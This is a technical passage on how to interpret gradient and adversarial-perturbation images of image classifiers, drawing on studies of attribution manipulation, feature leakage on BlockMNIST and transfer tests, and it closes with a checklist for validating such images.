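Some pictures show the gradient of a single class's raw score, before the classifier converts the scores into probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that this gradient can look like anything without changing the model's answers.

Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the raw scores for an image x. The probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

Adding the same function h(x) to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Since exp(sₖ + h) = exp(sₖ) × exp(h), every term in the fraction is multiplied by exp(h), which cancels. For example, scores of 5 and 3 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do scores of 105 and 103.

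The gradient of score k, however, is now the old gradient plus the gradient of h, and nothing restricts h. To make the gradient at an image x₀ look like a chosen picture v, let

h(x) = (v − the gradient of sₖ at x₀) · x

The gradient of h is the part in brackets, so the new gradient of the score at x₀ is exactly v. Even if v is a drawing of a teapot, the classifier gives every image the same probabilities as before.

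The cross-entropy loss, which is the usual loss for classifiers, is unaffected. For the correct label y it is

loss = −s_y + log(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

Adding h to every score changes the first term by −h and the second by +h. These changes cancel, so the loss for each image stays the same, and so does its gradient. The earlier formula for the gradient on digits gives the same result because its prediction errors add up to zero, so anything added equally to all the score gradients cancels out.

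The warning therefore applies to pictures made from raw scores and to images made by raising one raw score. Perturbations computed from the loss, or from the difference between two raw scores, are unaffected because h cancels in both cases.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) made such a change to a real ImageNet network. Heatmaps based on the altered network's raw scores highlighted the upper left corner whatever the image's class, while those based on the probabilities did not change. Nobody would make this alteration by accident, but the ordinary loss does not rule out milder versions, because its value is the same with or without h.

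Loss gradients have a different weakness. Srinivas and Fleuret note that a tiny, rapid ripple in the loss can change its gradient a great deal. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000 × the value of one pixel) to the loss changes it by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by up to 10. The worst-case loss within any budget also changes by at most 0.001, but the ripple could send an attack that follows the gradient in the wrong direction.

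A ripple in the loss is easy to detect by taking a small step and comparing the predicted rise with the actual one. If the slope at a pixel is 10, the predicted rise from changing that pixel by 1/255 is about 0.04, but the ripple can add at most 0.002.

### What a model responds to and what it uses

A strong gradient in one part of an image does not necessarily mean that the model used that part to reach its answer. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this inference on BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which pixels mattered.

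Each BlockMNIST image has two 28×28 blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other, called the null block, contains the same square pattern in every image and carries no information about the label. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of test images correctly. When Shah and colleagues set every pixel of the null block to zero, almost none of the predictions changed, so the networks were not relying on it. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

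Shah and colleagues use the term feature leakage for cases where the gradient for one image highlights places where the digit appears in other images. To test this, they built a version of the dataset in which the digit was always at the top. The standard networks' gradients then highlighted only the top block.

A small example shows how leakage can arise. Suppose an image has five positions. One position, chosen at random, contains the label, +1 or −1, and the others contain 0. A classifier that adds the five numbers and uses the sign of the total is always right. The gradient of the total is 1 at every position, including the four that contain 0.

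An L∞ perturbation of just over 0.2 at all five positions reverses the sign of the total. A classifier that uses the sign of the number furthest from zero would be more robust, withstanding any perturbation below 0.5. Its gradient is 1 at the position that contains the label and 0 elsewhere. Shah and colleagues prove that a very wide standard network can spread its gradient equally over all possible positions, even though it is flexible enough to pick out the right one. In their experiments on such data, a standard network did this, while an adversarially trained one highlighted only the right position.

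The gradient of the summing classifier is correct, because a change at an empty position really would affect the total. The mistake is treating sensitivity to a possible change as evidence of what the classifier used in the original image. An adversarial perturbation that forms a recognisable pattern in the background may therefore depend on a response that plays no part in classifying the unaltered picture. One can test whether a region mattered by replacing it with something neutral and checking whether the classifier's answer changes.

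Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, confirmed the leakage on BlockMNIST with a different saliency method, in a network that was 99.17% accurate. They interpret their picture as evidence that the network wrongly uses the null block in its decisions. But Shah and colleagues' networks had similar pictures, and their predictions stayed the same when the null block was blank, so the picture alone does not support that conclusion. Yang and colleagues' network could still use the null block, and the same blanking test would show whether it does.

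Shah and colleagues also tested photographs, where nobody knows in advance which pixels matter. They ranked each image's pixels by the size of the gradient, made one dataset with only the top-ranked pixels and another with only the bottom-ranked, and trained a new network on each. For standard networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, the bottom-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy than the top-ranked ones when each dataset kept less than 40% of the pixels. For robust networks, the top-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy. The results were similar for gradients of the loss.

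This suggests that the most useful information is often not where a standard gradient is strongest. The test is less conclusive than BlockMNIST, because the new networks may learn different features from the original one. They may also learn from the pattern of missing pixels, which for a robust network could itself outline the object.

### Patterns that nobody recognises

The opposite mistake is to dismiss speckle as meaningless. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues showed that a new network can learn about a class from a perturbation that looks like noise to people. Researchers can check a pattern by training a new network on it or by testing whether it transfers to another network.

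Dark areas of a gradient image can mislead too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that a feature may have a large effect on the prediction even though its gradient is near zero. For example, a model might look for two strokes and score an image by the number it finds, up to a maximum of 1. If both strokes are clearly present, weakening either one slightly doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero at both. Erasing both lowers the score from 1 to 0. A test that removes whole regions, including combinations of them, can reveal such features.

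A failed test also doesn't prove that information is missing. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* describes a face-recognition network whose gradients visibly traced eyes, a nose and a mouth. A standard attack that tries to reconstruct faces from the network succeeded in only 10.5% of attempts, which suggested that the network revealed little, but an attack adapted to the network succeeded in 69.2%. In this case the gradient images were a better guide than the first test, and it was right to design a second test in response to them.

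### When a perturbation makes correct predictions

Gradient images deserve more trust when researchers can use them to predict something they did not already know. For example, Gaziv and colleagues' perturbations changed the category that people reported, which the researchers could not have established just by looking at the difference images. A forced choice between two labels also tests a prediction, but the experiments with people showed that it is weaker evidence.

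Other networks can provide a similar test. Srinivas and Fleuret started from random images and followed the gradient to increase a class's raw score, using CIFAR-100 networks trained in different ways. A separately trained network recognised the intended class in 59% of the images from a standard network and in 80% of those from a network trained with a penalty on large gradients. It recognised only 16% of the images from a network trained to make its scores describe realistic images less well, although that network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was 75%, close to the standard network's 78%.

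The derivation shows that raw-score gradients could have contained anything. These results show that they contained class information an independent network could use in both the standard network and the one with the penalty. The third network shows that good accuracy does not guarantee that the gradients contain such information.

Srinivas and Fleuret also used the gradients of one network to predict the behaviour of another. They set the pixels that had the weakest gradients to the image's average colour and measured how well a standard network still classified the result. Gradients from the network with the penalty identified unimportant pixels better than the standard network's own gradients did. They are therefore useful for locating the pixels a classifier needs, but they do not necessarily describe the standard network's sensitivity to small perturbations.

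In *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, Chan, Tay and Ong (2019) used only unperturbed images to train networks to produce input gradients like those of a robust network. The new networks became robust, even when their architecture differed from the original's, and in some cases were nearly as robust as a network trained adversarially from scratch. Part of the gain may come from copying the size of the robust network's gradients, which are usually small. But Ganz and colleagues obtained robustness by controlling only the gradients' direction, so direction probably matters as well.

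### A checklist for perturbation images

The checks below are listed roughly in order of effort, starting with the easiest. Each supports only the claim beside it. For example, a test of the model cannot establish what people see.

| Step | Check | Claim that a positive result supports | What the claim is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Save the perturbed image, measure it against the untouched original, and run the model on it. | A change of this size alters this model's answer. | The model |
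| 2 | Draw a random perturbation of the same size with the same clipping, multiplier and colours. | The pattern comes from the direction of the perturbation, and not from its size or the display. | The perturbation image |
| 3 | Choose the images at random in advance and count how many show the pattern. | The pattern is common for this model and kind of image. | The model |
| 4 | Repeat the attack on a copy with random weights, and compare several random copies with each other. | The pattern depends on what the model has learned. | The model |
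| 5 | Repeat the attack on networks from other training runs and with other architectures. | The pattern is typical of a group of models. | Models of that kind |
| 6 | Replace the highlighted region of the original image with neutral content and see whether the answer changes. | The model needs that region for its ordinary answer. | The model |
| 7 | Test the perturbation on a separately trained network, or train a new network on relabelled perturbed images. | The perturbation contains something that other models associate with the class. | Models and their training data |
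| 8 | Ask people which of two perturbed versions looks more like the target class. | The perturbation conveys at least a faint resemblance. | Human perception |
| 9 | Ask other people to label the clean, perturbed and randomly perturbed images, with every class and "none of these" available. | The perturbation has changed the human label. | The image's class, as people judge it |
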